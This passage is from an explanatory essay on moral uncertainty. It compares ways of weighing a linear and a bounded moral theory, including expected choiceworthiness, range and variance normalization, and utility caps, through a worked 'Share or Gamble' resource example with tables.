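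They argue that the difference is real because the theories differ on why it is good to save a life. On the second theory there are two reasons, the person's welfare and Sophie's relationship to them. It would also be fitting for Sophie to feel disappointed if she came to believe the first theory, and to feel a new connection to strangers if she came to believe the second. A method that uses only the shape of each theory's rankings could not tell the two theories apart.

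Even if a universal scale exists, we still have to find where L and B belong on it. Sophie can place her two new theories by comparing each with the view she used to hold, but a principal choosing between L and B may have no such reference point. MacAskill and colleagues propose that the principal spread its credence over versions of L with different stakes. Some versions are clearly less plausible than others. A prioritarian theory on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism, for example, deserves very little credence. The principal can then use MEC without settling on a single K, but its choices depend on those credences.

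Anyone who accepts the account must also believe in degrees of choiceworthiness that exist independently of anyone's deliberation. Riedener defends a constructivist alternative that he thinks needs fewer metaphysical assumptions. On his view, comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation, guided by epistemic norms, about what one ought to do given one's uncertainty. One candidate norm is conservatism, which means revising one's existing beliefs as little as possible.

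Constructivism would let us infer K from choices. If a principal with 1% credence in L concluded, after ideal deliberation, that Share and Gamble were equally appropriate, K would be 792, the value at which MEC ranks them equally. If it concluded only that Share was right at 1% credence and Gamble was right at 50%, K would be somewhere between 8 and 792. An intolerable recommendation would then count against the K that produced it. But the same comparison has to apply in every choice, and L is linear, so a principal that settles the value of one galaxy on L has also settled the value of 20 billion. It may then have to either accept swamping in large cases or revise its judgments about small ones.

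MacAskill and colleagues object that views of this kind get the explanation backwards. They describe Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of it to the very poor. It seems appropriate for her to donate, but only because we can already see that the choice matters much more if Singer is right; we don't infer how much it matters from the judgment that she should donate. The objection is serious for a principal who wants K to justify a choice, since a K derived from that choice can't justify it, but less serious for one who wants to check whether its judgments about different cases are consistent.

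### Copies of every size

On the universal scale account, multiplying all of a theory's values by any positive number k gives a distinct theory. A principal may therefore need some credence in a copy of L for every possible k. If B's ceiling stays fixed, MEC treats these copies as one theory whose K is the credence-weighted average of theirs.

The average K can be very different from the most probable one. Suppose a principal has 1% credence in L, with 99% of that credence in a version where K is 20 and 1% in a version where K is a million. The average K is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,020, so the principal gives up its safe tenth for an 11% chance of total control. The version responsible for this choice has only 0.01% of the principal's total credence.

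The average may not be finite. Suppose half of the principal's credence in L is in a version with a K of 20, a quarter in one with a K of 40, an eighth in one with a K of 80, and so on. Each of these infinitely many versions adds 10 to the average, so the average is infinite. It can be finite only if the principal's credence falls faster than the stakes rise. B can have copies too, and if its average is also infinite, MEC has to compare two infinite quantities.

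One response is to leave out any theory we know to be false, even if our credence in it is above zero. This comes from knowledge-first decision theory, which lets people ignore possibilities they know are not actual. Baker thinks the response works against a mugger who promises astronomical rewards, because we plausibly know the mugger is lying. But Baker argues that we can't know that every extreme copy of every moral theory is false.

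We usually choose between moral theories by comparing what they recommend and how they explain it. A theory and its copy recommend the same things, explain them in the same way, and are equally simple and general. The mugger's story explains the evidence much less well than the hypothesis that he is lying, but an extreme copy has no comparable disadvantage compared with the original. We would have to reject the copy on intuition alone, and Baker doubts that intuition can rule out every such copy of every theory.

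Baker's other argument, which he credits to Sebastian Liu, uses a principle about knowledge. If you glance at a hall that contains exactly fifty people and judge that it holds at least fifty, you don't know that you are right, because you would probably have made the same judgment if there had been forty-nine. Suppose you reject a copy of some theory for being fanatical, and its multiplier is the smallest that makes it so. You would probably also have rejected a copy with a multiplier 0.0000001 lower, which isn't fanatical, so you don't know that the first copy is false. This argument works only near the boundary. It doesn't cover a copy with a billion times that multiplier, so the case for taking the most extreme copies seriously rests on the argument from explanation.

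That argument depends on what a copy is. Baker's copies share all of the original theory's explanations, whereas Sophie's two theories differ over why welfare matters. One could accept that her case makes sense and still deny that stakes can be a million times higher for no reason. Someone who takes this view can reject most of Baker's copies, but must also give up the claim that every multiplier yields a distinct theory. The view also does not prevent swamping by total utilitarianism, whose stakes are high because it counts so many lives.

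### Three views of the future

In practice, a principal might fix K by choosing two outcomes and assuming that the difference in value between them is equally large on every theory. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, from the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), tests this method on three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. Value is unbounded on the first view, bounded above and below on the second, and bounded only above on the third. "Common-sense utopia" is a future of about a hundred billion free and very happy people, living on or near Earth.

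| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If we average the three views' numbers as they stand, common-sense utopia is worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. That makes it as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. But averaging the numbers this way assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. Forethought calls this choice of scale "entirely arbitrary", since multiplying a view's row by any positive number doesn't change how that view ranks options.

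Forethought also compares two strategies for the future. The safety-focused strategy has a 5% chance of leading to a eutopia (a near-best future), a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused strategy has a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If we take the eutopia to be the best feasible future and the dystopia to be the worst, the numbers in the table give these results:

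| Difference assumed equal on all views | Chance of the best future that is as good as a sure common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 53% | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 40% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Worst to extinction | 40% | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Extinction is worth zero in every row, but the units differ, so values can only be compared within a row. With the first anchor, the upside-focused strategy is far worse than extinction because the view with no lower bound contributes an enormous loss in the dystopia. With either of the other anchors, that loss shrinks and the strategy is better than extinction. The ranking changes only because we chose a different pair of outcomes to hold equal.

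Forethought rejects all three anchors because they make a theory's weight depend on the size of the universe that we can affect. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these anchors, this discovery would have required someone to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight, even when choosing between the same options with the same effects. Forethought finds it absurd that a theory should become irrelevant because there turns out to be more of what it values.

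Forethought considers two other methods more plausible. One rescales the views so that each view's values have the same variance across possible outcomes. By Forethought's calculation, this makes the safety-focused strategy only slightly more attractive than the other.

The other method compares the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above plausibly agree about how bad suffering is, since both count each additional bad in full. The two bounded views plausibly agree about the value of good futures, since any reason for setting the upper bound at a particular level applies to both. Together, these comparisons put all three views on one scale. Using the numbers in the table, we multiply the unbounded view's row by 10,000 so that its worst future matches that of the view bounded only above. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the others.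 A chance of about 0.026% of the best future is as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and the upside-focused strategy is worth about ten times as much as the safety-focused one. The upside-focused strategy is also far better in Forethought's calculation, which uses its own assumptions about the numbers.

Forethought doesn't choose between these two methods, and it describes its conclusions as tentative. With both methods, though, the difference between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. Forethought concludes that unbounded views should probably determine most comparisons between options that are all better than extinction. It also mentions a way to resist this conclusion. If we didn't yet know what the universe was like, supporters of an unbounded view would want most of their influence to be in universes where far more value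 is possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. On this approach, unbounded views should have very little influence in our universe.

### Two anchors for Share and Gamble

For L and B, the counterpart of the anchor from extinction to the best future is to assume that controlling everything is equally valuable on both theories, so that K is 1. The main alternative is to assume that the theories agree about the first small unit of resources, and differ only because B stops counting at 5%. This resembles Tarsney's use of shared content. B grows by 20 for each unit of x at first and L grows by K, so K is 20. The principal's acceptance threshold is then as follows:

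| Credence in L | Threshold if K = 1 | Threshold if K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1% | 84.9% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 14.3% |

Gamble offers a 20% chance, so a principal with 50% credence in L takes it if K is 20 and refuses it if K is 1. If K is 1, the principal takes Gamble only if its credence in L is above about 89%.

Neither anchor produces swamping at 1% credence, but this depends on how much there is to control. In a simple version of Forethought's objection, the principal discovers that the reachable universe is a thousand times larger than it thought, while Share and Gamble still involve the same amounts of resources. If total control must still be equally valuable on both theories, each galaxy is now worth a thousandth as much on L. A principal with 99% credence in L would have taken Gamble before the discovery and must now take Share, although neither option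 has changed.

The anchor at the first unit avoids this result, because the value of each galaxy on L stays the same. But K, which measures the value of controlling everything, rises from 20 to 20,000. If the principal must choose between a safe tenth of the enlarged universe and a chance of all of it, its threshold at 1% credence in L is 10.4%, and L has swamped B. So assuming equal value for total control prevents swamping only by making a galaxy's value on L depend on the size of the universe, while comparing the theories on small amounts allows swamping again.

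A principal who can't decide between the two anchors might still know enough to act. If it is sure only that K is between 1 and 20, it should take Share when its credence in L is below about 29% and Gamble when that credence is above about 89%. Between those figures, splitting its credence evenly between the anchors does not settle the choice, because the effective K depends on which theory's stakes the principal is unsure about. At equal credence in L and B, it should take Gamble if it holds B's ceiling fixed and averages the value of total control on L, which gives an effective K of 10.5. It should take Share if it instead holds the value of total control on L fixed and averages B's ceiling (then either 1 or 1/20), which gives an effective K of about 1.9.

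## Giving theories equal say by range or variance

A principal that cannot find out how the stakes on L compare with those on B can instead choose the value of K that keeps either theory from having more influence than its credence warrants. The principle of equal say holds that theories with the same credence should have the same influence on the principal's decisions. To follow it, the principal normalizes the theories by rescaling each one so that some measure of the spread of its values is the same for all of them, and then applies MEC to the rescaled values.

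Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show how easily a choice of scale can favour one theory over another. If we assume that total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person in them, total utilitarianism settles almost every real decision about population, whereas average utilitarianism does so if we assume that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

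We might normalize theories to find out how they really compare, to replace the real comparisons on the grounds that using them gives high-stakes theories too much power, or to provide a scale for theories that have no real comparison. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to the first purpose, but they think it is clearly relevant to the other two.

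### The range rule

Ted Lockhart proposed the first method of this kind in 2000 and called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It treats the best option as equally good on every theory, and the worst option as equally bad. The calculation is

normalized value of A = (CW(A) − lowest CW) / (highest CW − lowest CW)

so each theory's values run from 0 to 1. A theory on which all options are equally good has no range to divide by, but it also has no effect on the choice, so the rule can leave it alone.

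For L and B, suppose we measure the range from controlling nothing to controlling everything. L runs from 0 to K and B runs from 0 to 1, so equal ranges require K to be 1, just as anchoring on total control did. The formula for the acceptance threshold then simplifies to

q* = (0.1p + 1 − p)/(p + 1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p

This is the credence-weighted average of L's threshold, 10%, and B's, 100%. Each extra percentage point of credence in L lowers the threshold by 0.9 points, so neither theory swamps the other. Gamble's 20% chance exceeds the threshold when p is above 0.8/0.9, again about 89%.

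The range rule is weak because it looks only at a theory's two extremes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine that Sophie has 99% credence in a bounded utilitarianism, whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all options into permissible and forbidden. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the range rule, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so she must not lie. Even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%, the lie would count as much as a hundred lives of agony. An almost certainly false theory therefore determines her choice, which giving theories equal say was supposed to prevent.

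### Normalizing by variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Variance normalization makes the variance equal for all theories:

normalized value of A = (CW(A) − mean CW) / standard deviation of CW

The principal subtracts each theory's mean from the values it assigns to the options, divides by its standard deviation, and chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted total. Statisticians call these rescaled values z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit, such as marks in two different exams. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the choice, because it changes every option's total by the same amount.

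In Sophie's case, the absolutist theory puts the options at two levels. If the options are evenly divided between them, the levels are two standard deviations apart. The utilitarian theory puts most options close together and few at the extremes, so one standard deviation is a tiny part of its range. Suppose that standard deviation is equivalent to 100 lives. The lie then counts for as much as 200 lives. With 1% credence in absolutism, it counts for about as much as two lives would on the utilitarian theory, so Sophie may lie to save a family of three.

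Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, calls Lockhart's choice of the maximum and minimum arbitrary, and asks why we should not equalize the distance from the mean to the maximum instead. Amartya Sen had earlier made a similar point about comparing people's utilities, with a rule that amounts to equalizing the distance from the minimum to the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both alternatives because they treat mirror images differently. Suppose one theory rates most options as nearly ideal and a few as terrible, and a second theory is the first turned upside down. The two should have equal say, but Sepielli's alternative gives more influence to the first and Sen's gives more to the second. Equalizing range or variance gives both theories the same influence.

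#### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' first argument is geometric. With two options, each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to them. A theory that assigns both options the same value lies on the diagonal and has no say, so it is natural to measure a theory's say by its distance from the diagonal. A theory that assigns −4 and 1 is about 3.5 units away, and one that assigns 3 and 4 is about 0.7 units away. To give them equal say, we multiply the second theory's values by five. The nearest point on the diagonal gives both options the theory's mean value, so the distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values. The same holds for any finite number of options.

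This argument assumes that we should measure distance in a straight line. If we instead use the largest difference along any one coordinate, the same reasoning supports the range rule. If we add up the differences along all the coordinates, it supports equalizing the average distance from the median. Straight-line distance has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that it is not obviously the right measure here.

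Their second argument uses the idea of voting power, the probability that a person's vote decides an election when nothing is known about how others will vote. Suppose we know nothing about how the principal divides its credence, and we add a tiny amount of credence in one theory. This can reverse the ranking of two options only if they were almost tied, and the probability of a reversal is proportional to how far apart the two options are under that theory. If equal say means an equal probability of changing the decision, we should make the average distance between pairs of options the same for every theory.

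But it also matters how much a theory gains from the change. Under utilitarianism, deciding whether a million people die is worth far more than deciding whether someone gets a pinprick. The gain from a reversal is also the distance between the two options, so the expected gain is proportional to that distance squared. The average squared distance between pairs is twice the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that variance normalization is the only method that equalizes theories' expected gains when the same scale is used to make decisions and to measure the gains. The proof assumes, among other things, that our initial ignorance is symmetrical between the options.

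The second argument supports variance over range more strongly, because neither version of it leads to the range rule. Neither argument shows that theories should have equal say.

### Share and Gamble under equal variance

The K that equal variance gives for L and B depends on which options we count. The simplest set contains only Share and Gamble. Their values are 0.1K and 0.2K on L, so each is 0.05K from the mean. On B they are 1 and 0.2, so each is 0.4 from the mean. Setting 0.05K equal to 0.4 gives a K of 8. MEC picks Gamble when K is greater than 8(1 − p)/p, so with K at 8 it picks Gamble when p is greater than 50%.

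With two options, any method that equalizes spread gives this result, because each theory has only one difference to rescale. The principal follows the more probable theory, so its attitude to risk is very unstable. With 51% credence in L, it gives up its safe tenth for any chance above 10% of total control, but with 49% credence it refuses even a 99% chance.

Now add a third option, Nothing, which leaves the principal with no resources and is worth zero on both theories. The mean on L is still 0.1K, and the squared distances from it are 0, 0.01K² and 0.01K², so the variance is 0.02K²/3. The mean on B is 0.4, and the squared distances are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.16, so the variance is 0.56/3. The variances are equal when K² is 28, or K is about 5.3. The cutoff rises to 8/13.3, or about 60%. (The range rule gives a similar result here, with a K of 5 and a cutoff of about 62%.)

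Finally, suppose we treat every guaranteed share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Values on L are then uniformly distributed from 0 to K, so their variance is K²/12. On B, values average 0.5 over the first 5% of shares and equal 1 over the rest, so the mean is 0.975. Their squares average one third over the first 5% and 1 over the rest, or about 0.9667 overall. The variance on B is therefore 0.9667 − 0.975², or about 0.016. Setting the two variances equal makes K² about 0.19 and K about 0.44.

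| Options counted | K | Credence in L above which the principal takes Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Share and Gamble | 8 | 50% |
| Share, Gamble and Nothing | 5.3 | 60% |
| All guaranteed shares from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 95% |

In the last case, equal variance makes the principal more cautious than equal range does. On B, 95% of the shares are perfect, so B's standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the loss from ending up with nothing. A principal with equal credence in L and B would need a 73% chance of total control before giving up its tenth, compared with 55% under the range rule.

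### Available options or all possible options

Narrow methods normalize over the options available in the current decision, and broad methods normalize over all the options the principal might ever face. Lockhart's version of the range rule is narrow.

Narrow methods can let an option that nobody would choose determine the outcome. Both L and B rank Nothing last. Yet a principal with 55% credence in L takes Gamble when Nothing is unavailable and Share when it is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a more realistic example. Abdullah awards philanthropic grants and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do. He has four applications, which the two versions of utilitarianism value as follows:

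| Application | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease in one area | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat research is not a serious contender. Without it, a principal who has equal credence in both versions and normalizes by variance should fund disease eradication. Adding it raises the standard deviation in the first column from about 4 to about 28 but hardly changes the one in the second. Normalizing therefore shrinks the first version's other differences to about a seventh of their former size, and the principal should now fund cash transfers. To avoid this, the principal need only judge that an application nobody would fund should not affect the choice between the three serious ones, whichever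 of those is best.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring spread only over undominated options. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. Cash transfers dominate the rat research, and Share dominates Nothing, so the rat research and Nothing would no longer affect the scale. For Share and Gamble, though, we would again follow the more probable theory. If the options are all the guaranteed shares, total control dominates every smaller share, so there is no spread left to measure. An undominated option that will not be chosen can still change the scale.

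Narrow methods can also give cyclic recommendations. Suppose the principal has 40% credence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A above C. When only two options are available, a narrow method picks the one ranked higher by the theories with more total credence. It therefore picks B over A (70% credence), C over B (70%), and A over C (60%).

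Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad methods, partly because of these circles and partly because narrow methods treat each decision as equally important on every theory. Telling a small lie may be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a major one for a Kantian, and only a broad method can reflect this. MacAskill and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Cotton-Barratt paper, tentatively prefer narrow methods, though they accept that removing options nobody would choose can then change the recommendation. But to use a broad method, a principal has to know where its options fall among all possible options, which seems close to impossible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that their account describes which choices are correct, and that a procedure people can follow is a separate matter.

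#### How to weight possible options

Both kinds of method must decide how much each option counts. Suppose four options are worth 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another, so that each theory has a variance of 54. If we count the fourth option twice because it can be carried out in two trivially different ways, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and we have to rescale the theories. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a weight, or measure, with the weights adding up to 1. Splitting an option then splits its weight, and both variances stay at 54.

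For broad methods, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by the principal's fundamental prior, the probability it would give to facing each option before it had any evidence. They would then average the variance over the sets of options it might face. If the principal used its current probabilities instead of the prior, the comparison between theories would change whenever it learned something about its future choices.

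The prior has a large effect on K. The 95% cutoff comes from a prior on which all shares from 0 to 100% are equally likely. If the principal instead spreads the weight evenly over shares from 0 to 5%, where both theories are linear, K is 20 and the cutoff is about 29%. If it then moves 1% of the weight to total control, K falls to about 3 and the cutoff rises to about 73%. Such a small weight matters this much because total control is twenty times as good as a 5% share according to L, but no better than a 5% share according to B. A principal could therefore justify either Share or Gamble over a wide range of credences by choosing a suitable prior, and the principle of equal say does not determine which prior to use.

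### Linear theories without a largest option

If there is no limit to the resources a principal might control, L has no best option, so the range rule gives no result. Variance normalization sometimes still works, because an unbounded set of values can have a finite variance if very large values are improbable enough. MacAskill and colleagues make this point and count it in the method's favour.

The variance is finite only if the prior's weight on larger numbers of galaxies falls fast enough. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 3/4 to controlling one galaxy, 3/16 to controlling two, 3/64 to controlling four, and so on, so that the weight falls to a quarter whenever the number of galaxies doubles. The mean is 1.5 galaxies, but the variance is infinite, because the square quadruples each time the weight falls to a quarter, so every possibility adds 3/4 to the average of the squares. If we treat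 division by an infinite standard deviation as giving zero, every finite difference on L disappears, and B settles any choice between finite amounts on which it is not indifferent, even at 99.9% credence in L. If the weight only halves at each doubling, the mean is also infinite, the variance is undefined, and the method cannot compare the theories at all.

A linear theory can lose almost all its influence even when its variance is finite. Let c be the share of resources at which B reaches its ceiling. If all guaranteed shares are equally likely, equal variance requires that

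K = √(4c − 3c²)

With c at 0.05, this gives the K of 0.44 above. If there turn out to be a thousand times more resources and reaching B's ceiling still takes the same amount, c falls to 0.00005 and K to about 0.014. The principal then needs more than 99.8% credence in L to choose a 20% chance of the new total over a safe tenth of it. Forethought's complaint about anchoring on total control applies here too, because L has less influence when there is more of what it values.

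A fixed prior over all possible universes would prevent this discovery from changing the scale. But the prior would already include universes far larger than ours, and their enormous values on L would raise L's standard deviation from the start. L would then have little influence in a universe of our size, as on the approach Forethought mentions for resisting unbounded views, and the principal would be almost as cautious as B.

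### Does equal say ignore real stakes?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues hope that normalization will prevent fanaticism, but Baker thinks it gives too much weight to theories on which little is at stake. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's view that we have very demanding obligations to help people in poverty and in Dudeism, a self-described religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is that life is complicated and we should take it easy. It seems that she should devote much more of her time and money to helping others than to bowling and drinking white Russians, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalizing the two views gives them equal influence over what she does. Sepielli's *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) had already made a similar objection to the range rule.

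Broad normalization can answer part of this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two ways the stakes can be higher on one theory. A decision may matter more than most other decisions according to that theory, or it may matter more on that theory than on another. The first kind can be measured without a unit common to both theories. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that eating meat is as bad as cannibalism, and that otherwise only their slight preference for its taste is at stake, a broad method can recommend vegetarian food, because this decision is unusually important on one view and trivial on the other. But if everything matters less on Dudeism than on Singer's view, neither a broad nor a narrow method can take that into account.

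MacAskill and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with a man named Meursault, who gradually comes to believe that nothing matters. He first decides that art has no value, then that other people's interests give him no reasons, and finally that his own happiness is worthless. He seems to think less and less is at stake. If spread determined the real stakes, each loss would have to make whatever he still valued more important, so the total at stake would stay the same until the final step, when it would drop to zero.

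Normalization also conflicts with some obvious comparisons between theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two versions of utilitarianism agree about humans, but only the second counts animals. A world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both, and adding 800 animals raises its value to 500 on the second. Equalizing the ranges reduces the value of the 100 humans on the second version to a fifth of their value on the first, even though the two versions disagree only about animals. Sepielli adds that we cannot be unfair to a theory in the way we can be unfair to a person, so if little is at stake on a theory, we should represent it that way.

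#### Using real comparisons where they exist

MacAskill and colleagues accept these objections to using spread as an account of how theories really compare. They recommend variance normalization only for theories that are not comparable. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on another, equal say does not ignore any such fact. For a principal with credence in both comparable and incomparable theories, they tentatively propose a mixed rule:

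1. Group the theories that can be compared, and put each group on its own common scale.
2. Rescale each group as a whole, so that the variance of all the values on its common scale equals the variance of each theory that stands alone.
3. Multiply each theory's rescaled values by the principal's credence in it, and choose the option with the highest total.

The two versions of utilitarianism would form one group, so the second step would not change the relative value they give to humans and animals. Differences in stakes within a group remain, but no group gets extra influence from an arbitrary choice of unit.

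Averaging the theories in each group before normalizing can give perverse results. Suppose a principal has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that stands alone and values options A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0. It also has a credence of 2/9 in a second theory with the same values, and 3/9 in a third that reverses them. The second and third are comparable with each other. Their average slightly favours C, and normalizing the average gives this slight preference the full weight of 5/9, so C wins. If the principal then gives up the second theory and keeps its credences in the other two in the same proportion, A wins with 4/7, even though the principal has lost credence in a theory that favours A. The mixed rule avoids this because it keeps the second and third theories separate when adding up the totals, so A wins in both cases.

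Whether the mixed rule prevents L from swamping B depends on whether the two theories are comparable. If they are not, the rule normalizes them by variance. If they agree on the value of the first small unit of resources, the rule has to respect that comparison, and L can again swamp B when there are enough resources to control.

A principal could still normalize theories that it knows how to compare. Suppose the real K is 10,000 and the principal's credence in L is 1%. Normalizing to equal variance over all guaranteed shares would raise its acceptance threshold from about 11% to 99.6%. But it would be deliberately ignoring a difference in stakes that it believes is real, so Baker's objection fully applies.

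## Capping how much any theory can count

Normalization rescales all of a theory's differences in value by the same factor. A cap limits large differences but leaves small ones almost unchanged, so a theory can still gain influence as the stakes rise, up to a point. One way to impose a cap is to consider only theories that already have a maximum value. Another is to accept every theory but convert choiceworthiness into a utility that levels off. The principal could also leave the values unchanged and ignore very improbable theories or extreme values.

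### Admitting only bounded theories

If the choiceworthiness each theory could assign were capped low enough, no theory could swamp the others. Some decision theorists, including Vann McGee, argue that a rational person's utility function must be bounded. If the bound is low enough, that person can ignore Pascal's mugger, because no promised reward is large enough to make up for the tiny chance of getting it. Baker asks whether a follower of MEC could get the same protection by claiming that every moral theory worth considering is also bounded.

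Baker argues that the theories worth considering cannot all be bounded, because total utilitarianism is one of them and has no bound. We could construct a similar theory on which choiceworthiness levels off as wellbeing increases, but that would be a rival theory, and having some credence in it does not remove all credence in total utilitarianism.

Baker also considers an argument that would exclude all unbounded theories. A theory's choiceworthiness function may just be a claim about which utility function it would be fitting for a person to adopt. If so, and if rational utility functions are always bounded, every theory worth considering is bounded too. Baker replies that it seems rational to value each additional happy day of life equally and to be risk-neutral about happy days, which requires an unbounded utility function.

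This reply only has to leave some doubt about the argument for bounds. Suppose a principal with 1% credence in L becomes 99% confident in that argument and moves 99% of its credence in L to B. It now has 0.01% credence in L, and under MEC, Gamble is the better option when K exceeds 79,992 instead of 792. On many linear theories, K easily exceeds that figure once other galaxies are within reach.

### A ceiling on utility

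A principal can instead accept unbounded theories and change the decision rule. It converts each option's choiceworthiness into utility, using a function that flattens out towards a fixed limit, and then maximizes expected utility. The flattening doesn't mean that the principal cares less about additional choiceworthiness. It represents aversion to risk, which orthodox expected utility theory models in this way. (For negative values the curve flattens towards a lower limit, which makes the principal risk-seeking about very bad prospects.)

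Baker's example uses the function

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and runs from −1 to 1. U(x) is therefore almost equal to x when x is small, and approaches 100 as x grows. Baker applies it to a choice between two options, for someone with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one:

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Credence-weighted total |
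|---|---|---|---|
| Modest option, choiceworthiness | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Extreme option, choiceworthiness | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |
| Modest option, utility | 9.97 | 5 | 9.97 |
| Extreme option, utility | 5 | 100 | 5 |

The cap reverses MEC's recommendation of the extreme option. Utility on the fanatical theory can't exceed 100, so at a credence of one in 100,000 the theory can add at most 0.001 to an option's total. This holds even if the theory assigns the extreme option infinite value, because U maps infinite value to 100, so the cap also ends infinitarian paralysis.

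Unlike MEC, this rule requires a zero point. Adding 1,000 to every value on one theory doesn't change how MEC ranks options, but with Baker's function it would push ordinary options on that theory up to a utility of about 100 and erase the differences between them. The principal must therefore decide what counts as zero on each theory, as well as how the theories' units compare.

Baker's main objection is that a ceiling can hide differences in stakes that ought to matter. He gives a second example, in which someone has a credence of 0.49 in one theory and 0.51 in another:

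| | Theory 1 (0.49) | Theory 2 (0.51) | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option favoured by theory 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Option favoured by theory 2 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

Ten times as much is at stake on theory 1, and the credences are almost equal, so it seems clear that the person should choose the first option. But U assigns about 100 to both 100,000 and 10,000, so the slightly more probable theory determines the choice.

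A higher ceiling would fix this case. If we replace both 100s in the function with 100,000, the first option wins by about 37,300 to 5,100. The modest option still wins in the earlier example, by about 10 to 6. But if we multiply the stakes on both theories in the second example by 100, both values reach the new ceiling and the wrong option wins again. A higher ceiling also gives improbable theories more influence. At 1% credence, a theory could add up to 1,000 to an option's total, enough to override B, on which nothing is worth more than 1.

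Any such ceiling also makes the principal willing to forgo enormous possible gains to avoid a slight increase in risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A principal who is unsure whether to cap at all must also weigh that doubt.

### Capping outcomes or capping theories

In Baker's examples, the only uncertainty is about which theory is true. Gamble also involves chance, so the principal has to decide whether to apply U before or after averaging over its possible results. The calculation below uses Baker's function, sets K at 10,000, and counts controlling nothing as zero.

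On L, a tenth of all resources is worth 1,000 and total control is worth 10,000. If the principal caps the value of each outcome, both have a utility of almost exactly 100. Share is then worth about 100 on L, and Gamble, with its 20% chance of success, is worth only about 20.

If the principal instead caps each theory's expected value, it first calculates expected values on L of 1,000 for Share and 2,000 for Gamble. After the cap, both again have a utility of about 100, and Gamble is still ahead on L, but only by about 0.0000004.

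| | No cap | Cap on each outcome | Cap on each theory's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on L | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble on L | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Share on B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble on B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total for Share, 99% credence in L | 990.01 | 99.01 | 99.01 |
| Total for Gamble, 99% credence in L | 1,980.002 | 19.802 | 99.002 |

With either cap, a principal that is 99% sure of L refuses Gamble, although L by itself ranks Gamble twice as high as Share.

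Capping outcomes turns L into a bounded theory. L's utility then reaches 99% of its maximum at about 2.6% of all resources, whereas B reaches its maximum at 5%. Even a principal certain of L would keep a guaranteed tenth of all resources rather than give it up for a 99% chance of total control.

When the cap applies to expected values, a principal certain of L still takes any chance of total control above 10%. But a small doubt is enough to change this. If the principal has 1% credence in B, it holds out for a chance of more than 99.99%. B decides the choice between Share and Gamble whenever credence in B is above about one in two million. This is swamping in reverse, since the theory with small stakes now settles the choice at very low credence. (Capping the final totals would not help, because an increasing function leaves their order unchanged and the principal would still follow MEC.)

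Baker chose a ceiling of 100 only as an example. For a cap on expected values, with K still at 10,000, other ceilings give these results:

| Ceiling | Credence in L above which the principal takes Gamble |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99995% |
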